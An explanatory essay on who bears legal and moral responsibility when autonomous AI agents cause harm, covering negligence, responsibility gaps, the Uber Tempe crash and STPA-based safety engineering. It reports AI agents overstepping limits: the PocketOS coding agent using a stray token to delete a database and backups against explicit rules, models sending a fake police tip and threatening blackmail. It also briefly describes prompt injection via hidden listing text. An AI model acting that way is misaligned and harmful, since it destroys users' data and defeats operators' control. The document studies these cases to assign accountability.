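# Who is responsible for the safety and reliability of autonomous AI systems: duties to users and third parties

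## Who builds and runs an autonomous AI system, and who can it harm?

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without a person approving each step. Self-driving cars are one example. Agents are another; they run on a language model and use software tools to search the web, edit files, send messages and make payments. Several organisations usually help build or run such a system, and the people it can harm include some who have never heard of it. Any account of who is responsible for its safety has to begin with what each of these parties does and can know.

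### From chatbot to agent

Experts have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) collected the views of more than 20 members of the country's legal community in a discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). According to the paper, three features matter most for legal purposes. Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs without human intervention between the instruction and the outcome. Planning is the ability to break a goal into smaller tasks, choose among ways of doing them and adapt when one fails. Tool use is the ability to change something outside the model, for example by running code, updating a database or operating a web browser. The range of tools usually determines how much damage a malfunction can do.

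Booking a flight shows what these features change. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. If the answer contains a wrong date or a fare that does not exist, the traveller can discover this on the airline's website before paying. An agent given the same request works in a loop. It makes a plan, takes a step, checks what happened and revises the plan until it has finished or has to ask a person something, as the AI company Anthropic describes in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. It compares fares on several airline sites, fills in the passenger's details, finds that the cheapest seat has gone, picks another and pays with a stored card. The traveller may first learn of a wrong date from the receipt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judges that agents' failures can cause greater harm than those of systems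 that only produce text or images for people to review, because humans have fewer chances to intervene.

How many chances remain is partly a design choice. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compared 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They placed each on a scale of autonomy according to the part left to the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who merely watches it. Seven of the 30 companies' products came with advertising for jobs such as filling in forms, ordering and booking. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had a confirmation gate at checkout, meaning a point at which the system must get a person's approval before it acts. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, went ahead on its own once the user had set the task. Two travellers could therefore type the same request and only one of them would get the chance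 to catch the wrong date. (The comparison rests on public documentation and correspondence with the companies; the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour.)

### The chain of actors

A language model needs other software to do things such as make a booking. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will count as an "AI system" under the Act because it usually has some form of interface. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails that the model operates under,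 and the environment, meaning the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. A mistake in any of these parts can undo good work in the others.

Different organisations may supply the parts. In the flight example, the model developer trains the model. A tool provider supplies the software that turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes in a browser. The system provider combines the model, tools and instructions into a booking agent. A travel company that puts this agent into its app is the deployer, and the traveller who types the request is the user. The traveller's sister is also coming on the trip, and the agent enters her passport number into forms. She is a third party because she does not supply, deploy or use the system. The airlines whose websites the agent operates are also third parties, though they are better able to protect themselves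 than she is.

IMDA's working group listed what each actor can and cannot control. The table condenses that list and adds what each actor is likely to know.

| Actor | What it controls | What it is likely to know | What it cannot see or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and method, safety tests, guardrails in the model, stated limits on use | The model's general tendencies and weaknesses | How others adapt the model, which tools they attach, what users ask for |
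| Tool provider | The tool's code, security, access controls and rate limits | How the tool behaves when it works correctly | When an agent will call the tool, and for what purpose |
| System provider | Instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, features for approval and monitoring | How the model and tools behave together in tests | How deployers will rely on the system, and the quality of the data they feed it |
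| Deployer | The use case, the agent's permissions and access to data, procedures for human oversight | Its own business, staff and customers | Design flaws in the system, the model's inner workings, outages of outside tools |
| User | The task, limits written into the request, approvals when the system asks for them | What they want, and what a mistake would cost them | Design flaws, tool outages, steps the system does not display |
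| Third party | Very little; can challenge a decision or seek a remedy | Often only that something has gone wrong | Decisions along the whole chain, and sometimes the agent's involvement |

The group's own list is longer, with nine entries, because it separates out the firms that provide platforms for building agents and those that provide or run the software coordinating many-step workflows. The group meant the categories as archetypes, and real arrangements often blur them. For example, a traveller who subscribes directly to a personal assistant has no deployer in between. The group briefly considered treating such a person as the deployer, because they set the agent's goals and limits, but decided to keep them as a user. The EU's AI Act uses fewer terms. It calls both model developers and system providers "providers", and it calls those who use a system professionally "deployers", so a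 private person booking a holiday is neither.

One company can also fill several roles in the table. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the system around it and can see how people use it, so it would struggle to argue that someone else held the relevant knowledge. By contrast, HubSpot, a business software company, offers Breeze, a product that runs only on OpenAI's models and lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can fully control or see into the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. This arrangement is much more common than OpenAI's. Nearly all of the 30 agents relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a flaw in one model could affect many products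 whose makers had no part in causing it.

The division of labour makes it hard to trace a harm to its source. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, describes this as the established "many hands problem", in which a victim may be unable to show that any one of many contributors caused the harm. Agents can make it worse by passing tasks to other agents, which may have different developers and users. A third party may also not know that an AI was involved. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or to third parties, that they were dealing with an AI.

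### Kinds of harm

The harms at issue fall into five broad kinds:

- Physical: a self-driving car hits a pedestrian.
- Financial: a booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day.
- Data: an agent exposes a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, a failure that Bengio and colleagues list among documented reliability problems.
- Reputational: a lawyer files a brief that cites court decisions an AI system made up.
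- Psychological: a user receives threats of blackmail from a chatbot, as happened with an early version of one leading product.

The legal brief and the blackmail threats came from systems that mainly produced text, and most of the possible consequences depended on a person acting on that text, whereas an agent could have filed the brief itself.

One mistake can also cause several kinds of harm in turn. If the booking agent enters the sister's passport number on a fraudulent travel site, she suffers a data harm. If a thief then takes out a loan in her name, she also suffers a financial harm, and the default on the loan may damage her reputation with lenders.

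Courts do not treat all these harms alike. According to Interface's brief, claims for compensation typically require material damage. This makes it difficult to claim for immaterial harm, such as a violation of a fundamental right, or for pure economic loss, such as missing out on a job. The problem may be somewhat smaller with agents because they act directly, which makes some of the harm they cause more tangible than that of other AI systems. For example, a wrong purchase is easier to prove than the effect of a misleading answer.

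### Four senses of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the stolen passport number may be asking four different things.

People who ask who is responsible may mean who or what caused the harm. The agent caused it by typing the number into the form. The thief also caused it, and so, in a weak sense, did the traveller who asked for a flight. Causing harm does not imply fault, and a machine or a storm can do it.

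They may mean who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew or should have known, and what they could have done. An engineer at the system provider who saw the agent fall for fake sites in testing and kept quiet is a plausible candidate, but the traveller probably is not. Philosophers disagree over whether an autonomous system can cause a harm for which nobody is to blame, known as a responsibility gap.

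Responsibility can also mean the job of preventing the harm. A manager at the travel company may have the job of deciding which websites the agent can visit. This kind of responsibility exists before anything goes wrong, and harm can still occur when a person carries it out well.

Finally, the question may be who has to pay, which can be someone who neither caused the harm nor did anything wrong. In the UK's scheme for self-driving vehicles, as Interface's researchers describe it, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from the party best placed to have prevented the accident, such as the manufacturer.

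The agent itself can be responsible only in the causal sense, because it is not a legal person, owns nothing and cannot pay. (Lawyers have long used the word "agent" for a person with authority to act on another's behalf. IMDA's group briefly explored whether the law on such agents could make a company liable for what its AI agent does, then gave priority to contract and tort.) Separating the senses of "responsible" also helps in reading contracts. A term that makes the user "responsible for the agent's actions" could mean that the user must watch what the agent does, or that the user bears the loss if it errs. A traveller who is asleep while the agent works cannot watch it, but could still have to bear the loss.

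### The legal terms

Contract law lets the parties decide in advance who bears which loss. The travel company can demand certain safeguards from the system provider, and the traveller accepts the travel company's terms of use. But under the doctrine of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The sister has signed nothing, so even a strict promise about passport data between the travel company and the system provider gives her no claim of her own.

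She would have to turn to tort, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. Its most common form is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Its elements are broadly the same across common law countries, and IMDA's group set them out in roughly this order:

1. Duty. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. In Singapore that depends on whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the relationship between the two was close enough, and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The travel company handles the sister's passport number, which helps her. Her link to the model developer is much weaker.
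2. Breach. The defendant must have fallen below the standard of care, the level of precaution that the duty requires. Letting the agent enter passport numbers on any website it came across might qualify.
3. Causation. The breach must have led to the loss. If the thief already had her number from somewhere else, the claim fails at this point.
4. Remoteness. The loss must not be too distant from the breach. What counts is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of that type. The travel company could not escape by showing that nobody had predicted this particular fake site.

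The claimant must also prove the amount of the loss. According to Interface's researchers, courts set the standard of care by looking to industry standards, best practice, academic research and official guidance, and they require more care as knowledge of a risk improves. The burden of proof normally lies with the injured person, who in the sister's case knows the least about how the system works. Courts and legislatures sometimes ease or reverse that burden where the technology is complex.

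Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. A well-known example in English law is the rule that grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The rule makes landowners liable when dangerous things escape from their land and cause harm. Legislatures usually confine strict liability to unusually dangerous activities and defective products. A product is defective, roughly, when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The claimant must prove the defect and the damage it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

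Countries differ on whether software counts as a product for this purpose. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers defects in AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Singapore's product liability rules apply only in narrow contexts and do not cover losses from AI, so the sister would have to prove negligence there unless she could rely on another statute.

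## Is anyone responsible for what the system does on its own?

Negligence claims and ordinary moral blame both require a careless person. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, there may be no such person, and he called this a responsibility gap. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, use the term more broadly, for any mismatch between how people attribute responsibility and how they think they ought to. The broader sense is useful because it also covers cases where people blame the wrong person.

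### Matthias's argument

Matthias had in mind machines whose software goes on learning in use, such as a lift that adjusts to the traffic in its building. The argument in *The responsibility gap* runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and know enough about how it will behave.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The manufacturer fixes the machine's behaviour and describes it in a manual. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers for the result. If it works as described, the operator who set it going does.
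3. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience. Nobody wrote the rules it ends up following, and often nobody can read them.
4. The manufacturer or operator therefore "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", a line that Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, quote from the paper. Without prediction there is little control.
5. So neither of them is responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible in their place.

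If this is right, a society that wants such machines has to accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they do.

Today's agents do not quite match the description. The model behind a booking agent, for example, may have stopped learning before its developer released it. But nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do on a web page it hasn't been tested on, so it is still unpredictable in use.

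The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to responsibility. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would type the sister's passport number into one particular fake site. But an owner who lets a vicious dog run loose is to blame even if he couldn't predict whom it would bite, because he knew enough about the risk. Matthias's conclusion requires the stronger claim that nobody can foresee even the general kind of harm, which is hard to believe of a booking agent that handles passports and money.

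### Many hands and other old excuses

Responsibility for computers was hard to pin down well before machines learned much. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), described four barriers:

- Many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had used this phrase in 1980 for decisions in government, where so many officials contribute that no single one seems to have made the decision. Large software projects work the same way.
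- Bugs. Programmers treat errors as inevitable, so a harmful error comes to look like bad weather and not like somebody's failure.
- The computer as scapegoat. A clerk or a company says that the computer made a mistake, and people stop asking questions.
- Ownership without liability. Software companies claim full property rights in their products while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

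All four of Nissenbaum's barriers also apply to agents. Companies describe made-up facts as a known limitation of language models, much as they once described bugs, and an agent that has "gone rogue" is easier to blame than a payroll program was. Unlike Matthias's gap, these barriers consist of habits, contracts and ways of organising work, which people can change. Nissenbaum recommended clearer standards of care and, for some software, strict liability.

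Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, describe how the many people involved in a system deflect responsibility onto one another. Engineers say they only build the technology and others decide how to use it. Users say they only used it for its intended purpose. Each is partly right, since nobody has complete control or a complete overview. Custers and colleagues conclude that many people have some control, and that each should carry a matching share of responsibility. Someone may have a duty to report a problem without having a duty to solve it. For example, an engineer at the model developer who notices that the model trusts fake travel sites cannot repair every product built on it, but can warn the system providers.

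The paper suggests that the law could presume everyone in the chain liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care. This would help a victim such as the sister, who cannot see what each company in the chain did, and it would give each company a reason to keep records. But it could also make small suppliers liable for products they barely influenced, and the paper concedes that it may discourage innovation and would not close every gap.

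### Is letting go a choice?

Several philosophers reply to Matthias that letting a machine act on its own is a human action for which someone can be responsible. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for the harm autonomous weapons inflict because they are in command, even if they do not pick each target. He rejects the assumption, used to argue for a responsibility gap, that commanders have no control over whether such weapons inflict harm.

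In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard starts from the idea that holding people responsible can mean asking for their reasons, judging their character or imposing sanctions. He argues that someone involved with an AI system will usually be a suitable target for at least one of these. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that those who believe in such gaps bear the burden of saying exactly when one occurs and why it would be so bad.

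These replies work well for the passport number if the travel company let its agent visit any website. In that case, the company chose not to limit the agent to the airlines' own sites, and that choice exposed the sister to an obvious risk, whatever the model did next.

Suppose the company did limit the agent, tested it for months and paid outsiders to attack it, and the agent still leaked the number by a route nobody had heard of. The company chose to deploy the agent and owes the sister an explanation. But if the explanation is good, it is hard to say what she should blame the company for. The important question is then Königs's question of why gaps matter. A careful driver may kill a child who runs into the road, and most people accept that nobody is to blame. An agent's accident may be no different, although someone still has to bear the loss from such residual harm.

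The critics' position is harder to defend when every company took a small risk. Suppose the model developer shipped a minor weakness, the system provider skipped one test, and the travel company gave the agent slightly more access than it needed. Each can answer for its own choice, but even taken together, these small faults may not seem proportionate to a ruined credit record. This is the many hands problem again, and pointing to the decision to grant autonomy does not solve it, because each of the three companies made part of that decision.

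Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the debate has treated several problems with different causes as one, and they distinguish four gaps. The last column below gives examples of what might help if an agent were involved.

| Gap | What is missing | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame or punish | Specific duties that a named person can meet or fail to meet |
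| Moral accountability | People in the chain who can understand and explain what the system did | Readable logs, and staff with the training to interpret them |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain an automated decision to citizens | A right to reasons and to a review when a public body uses the agent |
| Active responsibility | Engineers and managers who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Time, training and authority for safety work |

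Fixing one gap can leave another open. Better logs would let the travel company explain the leak, but if they showed that everyone had behaved well, there would still be no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a general remedy. Roughly, the system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

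### The nearest human

One of the liability gaps that Custers and colleagues list arises when the law holds the wrong person liable, often just the human closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator, who had only limited control, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the crew to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Much of the discussion afterwards centred on the pilots' errors.

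On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path hard to predict. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to avoid needless emergency braking,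 so the car began to slow and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were paying attention.

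The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and it found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

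Tempe fits Elish's description only in part, because Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death and, unlike Elish's typical operator, was at fault. Still, the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least say over the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the use of a lone operator. People are also poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, which limits what any company can expect from human oversight. The crash supports Matthias's argument even less, because investigators traced it to decisions that people at Uber had made and could explain, and hard-to-explain behavior by a learning machine played little part.

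Experiments suggest that the public leans the same way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to allocate blame in invented cases where a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. The main driver and the backup driver could each be human or machine. In some cases the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly took over, so only the backup was at fault. In others the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. This second pattern matches what happened in Tempe. The researchers warned that it might make juries too lenient about faults in automated cars.

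People sometimes blame the machine itself. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 participants each, measuring eight notions of responsibility in scenarios adapted from real bail decisions. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same decision, but they assigned more of the present and future duties, such as taking charge of the task, to humans. Both studies used short hypothetical cases, whereas a jury hears weeks of evidence. If their findings carry over, though, a victim can lose out when blame falls mainly on an operator with little money or on a machine, which has no money.

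### What the law expects people to foresee

Courts were deciding who was liable for unexpected accidents long before AI agents existed. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas shelter, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and an unexpected explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable type of injury, even if the explosion was not. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotten boat on its land. The council accepted that a child might fall through the planks, but the actual accident happened when two teenagers jacked the boat up to repair it and it fell on one of them. The council was still liable because it should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt.

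A direct answer to Matthias is that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and done things that nobody can undo, so a company that deploys one knows or ought to know about the risk of that kind of harm. The agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the company.

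This works well for a self-driving car, since everyone knows that cars hit people. The type of harm is much harder to state for a general-purpose agent. During testing, Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Suppose the booking agent falsely reported the traveller's sister for using a fake passport. The outcome would depend on how broadly the court described what happened. Few people would have expected software that books flights to falsely accuse someone of a crime, but almost anyone would have expected that it could cause harm by sending an unauthorised message.

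Blycha and colleagues choose the broad description, but theirs covers how an agent misbehaves more than what the victim suffers, and courts usually classify the victim's injury. Claimants can lose on this point, as happened in *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), one of the cases Blycha and colleagues cite for the rule. A man developed a serious psychiatric illness after seeing dead flies in an unopened bottle of water. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his claim because a person of ordinary resilience would not foreseeably have reacted that way. Even if the harm was foreseeable, the sister would still have to show that the travel company ought to have taken some further precaution.

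Outside negligence, the rule may not help at all. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates a team of smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. Under US copyright law, the user has not deliberately copied anything, did not know about the copying, and may have had no practical way to supervise it. The developer can reply that the product has many lawful uses. Each defence draws on precedent, and together they leave the copyright owner with no one to sue.

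The example depends on nobody having noticed anything. After the first complaint, or a look at the logs, the user or deployer would find it harder to plead ignorance. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to go further and treat the agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would infer intent from the goals the agent pursued, foresight from its predictions, and the level of care from its safety features. This has the advantage of keeping liability on humans, but it could also hold people to intentions they never had if the agent drifted far from what anyone had asked for.

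Hacking laws have a similar weakness. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that such laws are poorly suited to agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warned that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a human could be prosecuted. Stanciuc contrasts this with the Trump administration's position that existing liability law will keep AI companies careful. Members of Congress have responded with proposals, including a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would require developers to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack or face liability.

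### "The AI did it" as a defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, directly addresses the scapegoating Nissenbaum described. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is broad enough to cover self-driving cars, agents and chatbots. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cites cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm as a reason for it.

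The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to a California Legislature analysis.

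If the sister sued in California, the travel company could not argue in its defense that its agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, or that the system provider was mostly to blame. The first argument is close to the one the statute forbids, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. AB 316 also creates no new duty, so she would still have to prove negligence or another ground for her claim.

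At the federal level, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the same excuse at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him objecting to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool carries out a person's instruction, people do not treat the tool itself as the problem. He also said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, the audit trails later showed the systems following instructions, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026).

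That last claim does not hold for every incident. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and the backups in about nine seconds. Brinsa points out that the agent broke PocketOS's explicit safety rules but never exceeded the access it had. Nobody had told the agent to do this, so responsibility is easier to trace through access than through instructions. People had left a powerful token within reach and built a platform that let the agent delete the data without a second confirmation.

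Ferguson's earlier record suggests a fairly limited view of what developers owe. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. In Ferguson's view, a company that sells a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break the law with it. The remarks in Austin were not a rule or a court decision. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which may show how far the chairman's view extends in practice. Even a successful FTC case would not give someone like the sister a claim of her own, because private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

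## What must the developer do to make the system safe?

A company that cannot blame its AI agent has to defend how it built the agent. Its developers decide what the system is for, work out how it could do harm, train and constrain the model, test the result, limit what the system can access, tell customers which risks remain, and monitor the system after release. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have done this kind of work for decades, and courts have long judged whether manufacturers did it well enough.

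### Uses and hazards

The developer starts by listing the system's intended uses and the unwanted uses it can expect. For example, if a company sells an agent that drafts emails, some customers will let it send emails they haven't read. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) recommend agents that do one job, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

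The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. One method, common in aviation, is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. Older methods look for the component that might break. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) credits Leveson with the insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The vibration triggers a touchdown signal, and the computer switches off the thruster in mid-air.

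An agent can fail even when no one attacks it and its tools all work. Doshi and colleagues imagine a calendar agent whose user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues that the treatment is the reason.

### A purchasing agent, step by step

Suppose a software company sells an agent that buys supplies for dental practices. It reads the stock list, compares suppliers' websites and pays with the practice's card. The practice is the deployer, its manager is the user, and the patients and suppliers are third parties. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018, divides the analysis into four steps.

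The analysts begin with losses, meaning anything of value that somebody stands to lose. Doshi and colleagues suggest listing everyone the agent affects, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. The practice could lose money, patients could lose their privacy or suffer an injury, and a supplier could ship goods that nobody pays for. From the losses the analysts derive hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough, and it has to be something the designers can influence. (The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.) This agent has at least three:

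- It commits the practice to spending that nobody authorised.
- It leaves the practice without the products its dentists specified.
- It sends information about patients to outsiders.

Turning each hazard around gives a safety constraint, such as "the agent must not commit the practice to spending that nobody authorised".

The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The manager instructs the agent, and the agent instructs the suppliers' websites. Stock counts and order confirmations flow back. Even a rough drawing can reveal a missing link. In this one, no line runs from the dentists to the agent, so it will receive no notice when they switch to another anaesthetic.

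In the third step, the analysts ask how each action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways, which the table applies to placing an order.

| Problem | What the agent does | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Orders no anaesthetic, because the stock list still counts expired cartridges | Patients with cancelled appointments |
| Incorrect | Buys a cheaper anaesthetic with a different ingredient | Patients who react badly to it |
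| Mistimed | Has a refrigerated product delivered while the practice is closed | The practice, and patients if staff use it anyway |
| Wrong sequence | Cancels the old supplier before the new one has confirmed | Patients, the old supplier |
| Prolonged | Keeps submitting the same order because no confirmation arrives | The practice, the supplier |
| Stopped early | Orders from the first of two suppliers and then crashes | The practice, its patients |

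Finally, they ask why each of these might happen. The agent might repeat an order because a supplier's website takes the payment but fails to load the confirmation page, so the agent records the order as failed and tries again. As with the spacecraft, the controller acts correctly on false information. To prevent this, the agent must check the practice's account for an existing order before resubmitting.

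The method does not guarantee that the analysts think of everything, and it does not estimate how likely each failure is. It does produce a written record linking each safeguard to the loss it should prevent, which may matter later in court. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. At that time, the leading AI companies had all published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards.

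### Training, permissions and tests

The developer can enforce a constraint by training the model to respect it, by writing it into the agent's instructions, or by building a barrier that works whatever the model does. Training and instructions make good behaviour more likely. They do not guarantee it, and a persistent attacker may need only one success. For example, someone could hide text in a product listing that tells visiting agents to send the practice's files to a given address. (Security researchers call this prompt injection. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to publish private data.)

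They therefore want separate software to inspect every tool call before it goes through, and to apply one of four rules. The purchasing agent's rules might look like this:

- Block any message to a supplier that contains data from patient records.
- Require a search for existing orders before each new order.
- Allow repeat orders of listed products below $300.
- Ask the manager to confirm a new supplier, a different medicine or anything above $300.

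Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar agent, using a program that searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the software for real agents. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so the rules would let through a patient file that someone had marked as public.

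The developer has to test the finished agent as well as the model inside it, using test cases drawn from the hazard analysis. One such test is to make the confirmation page fail and count how many orders the agent places. The number of tests needed is a statistical question about reliability.

### The safety case

A safety case brings this work together in "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

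The top claim in the purchasing agent's safety case might be that the agent is acceptably safe for buying routine supplies at small dental practices. A claim below it could be that the agent cannot spend more than $2,000 a month. The argument is that the card issuer declines any charge that would exceed that limit, whatever the agent attempts. The evidence is a record of tests in which the agent tried to exceed it. For other claims, the developer might need expert judgement, a comparison with human purchasing staff, or research into the model's inner workings. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes all three among its kinds of evidence.

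People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence supports the claim. A reader who sees only test results cannot tell whether the right tests were run.

Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism: AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In other industries, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release and rely on the developer having found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

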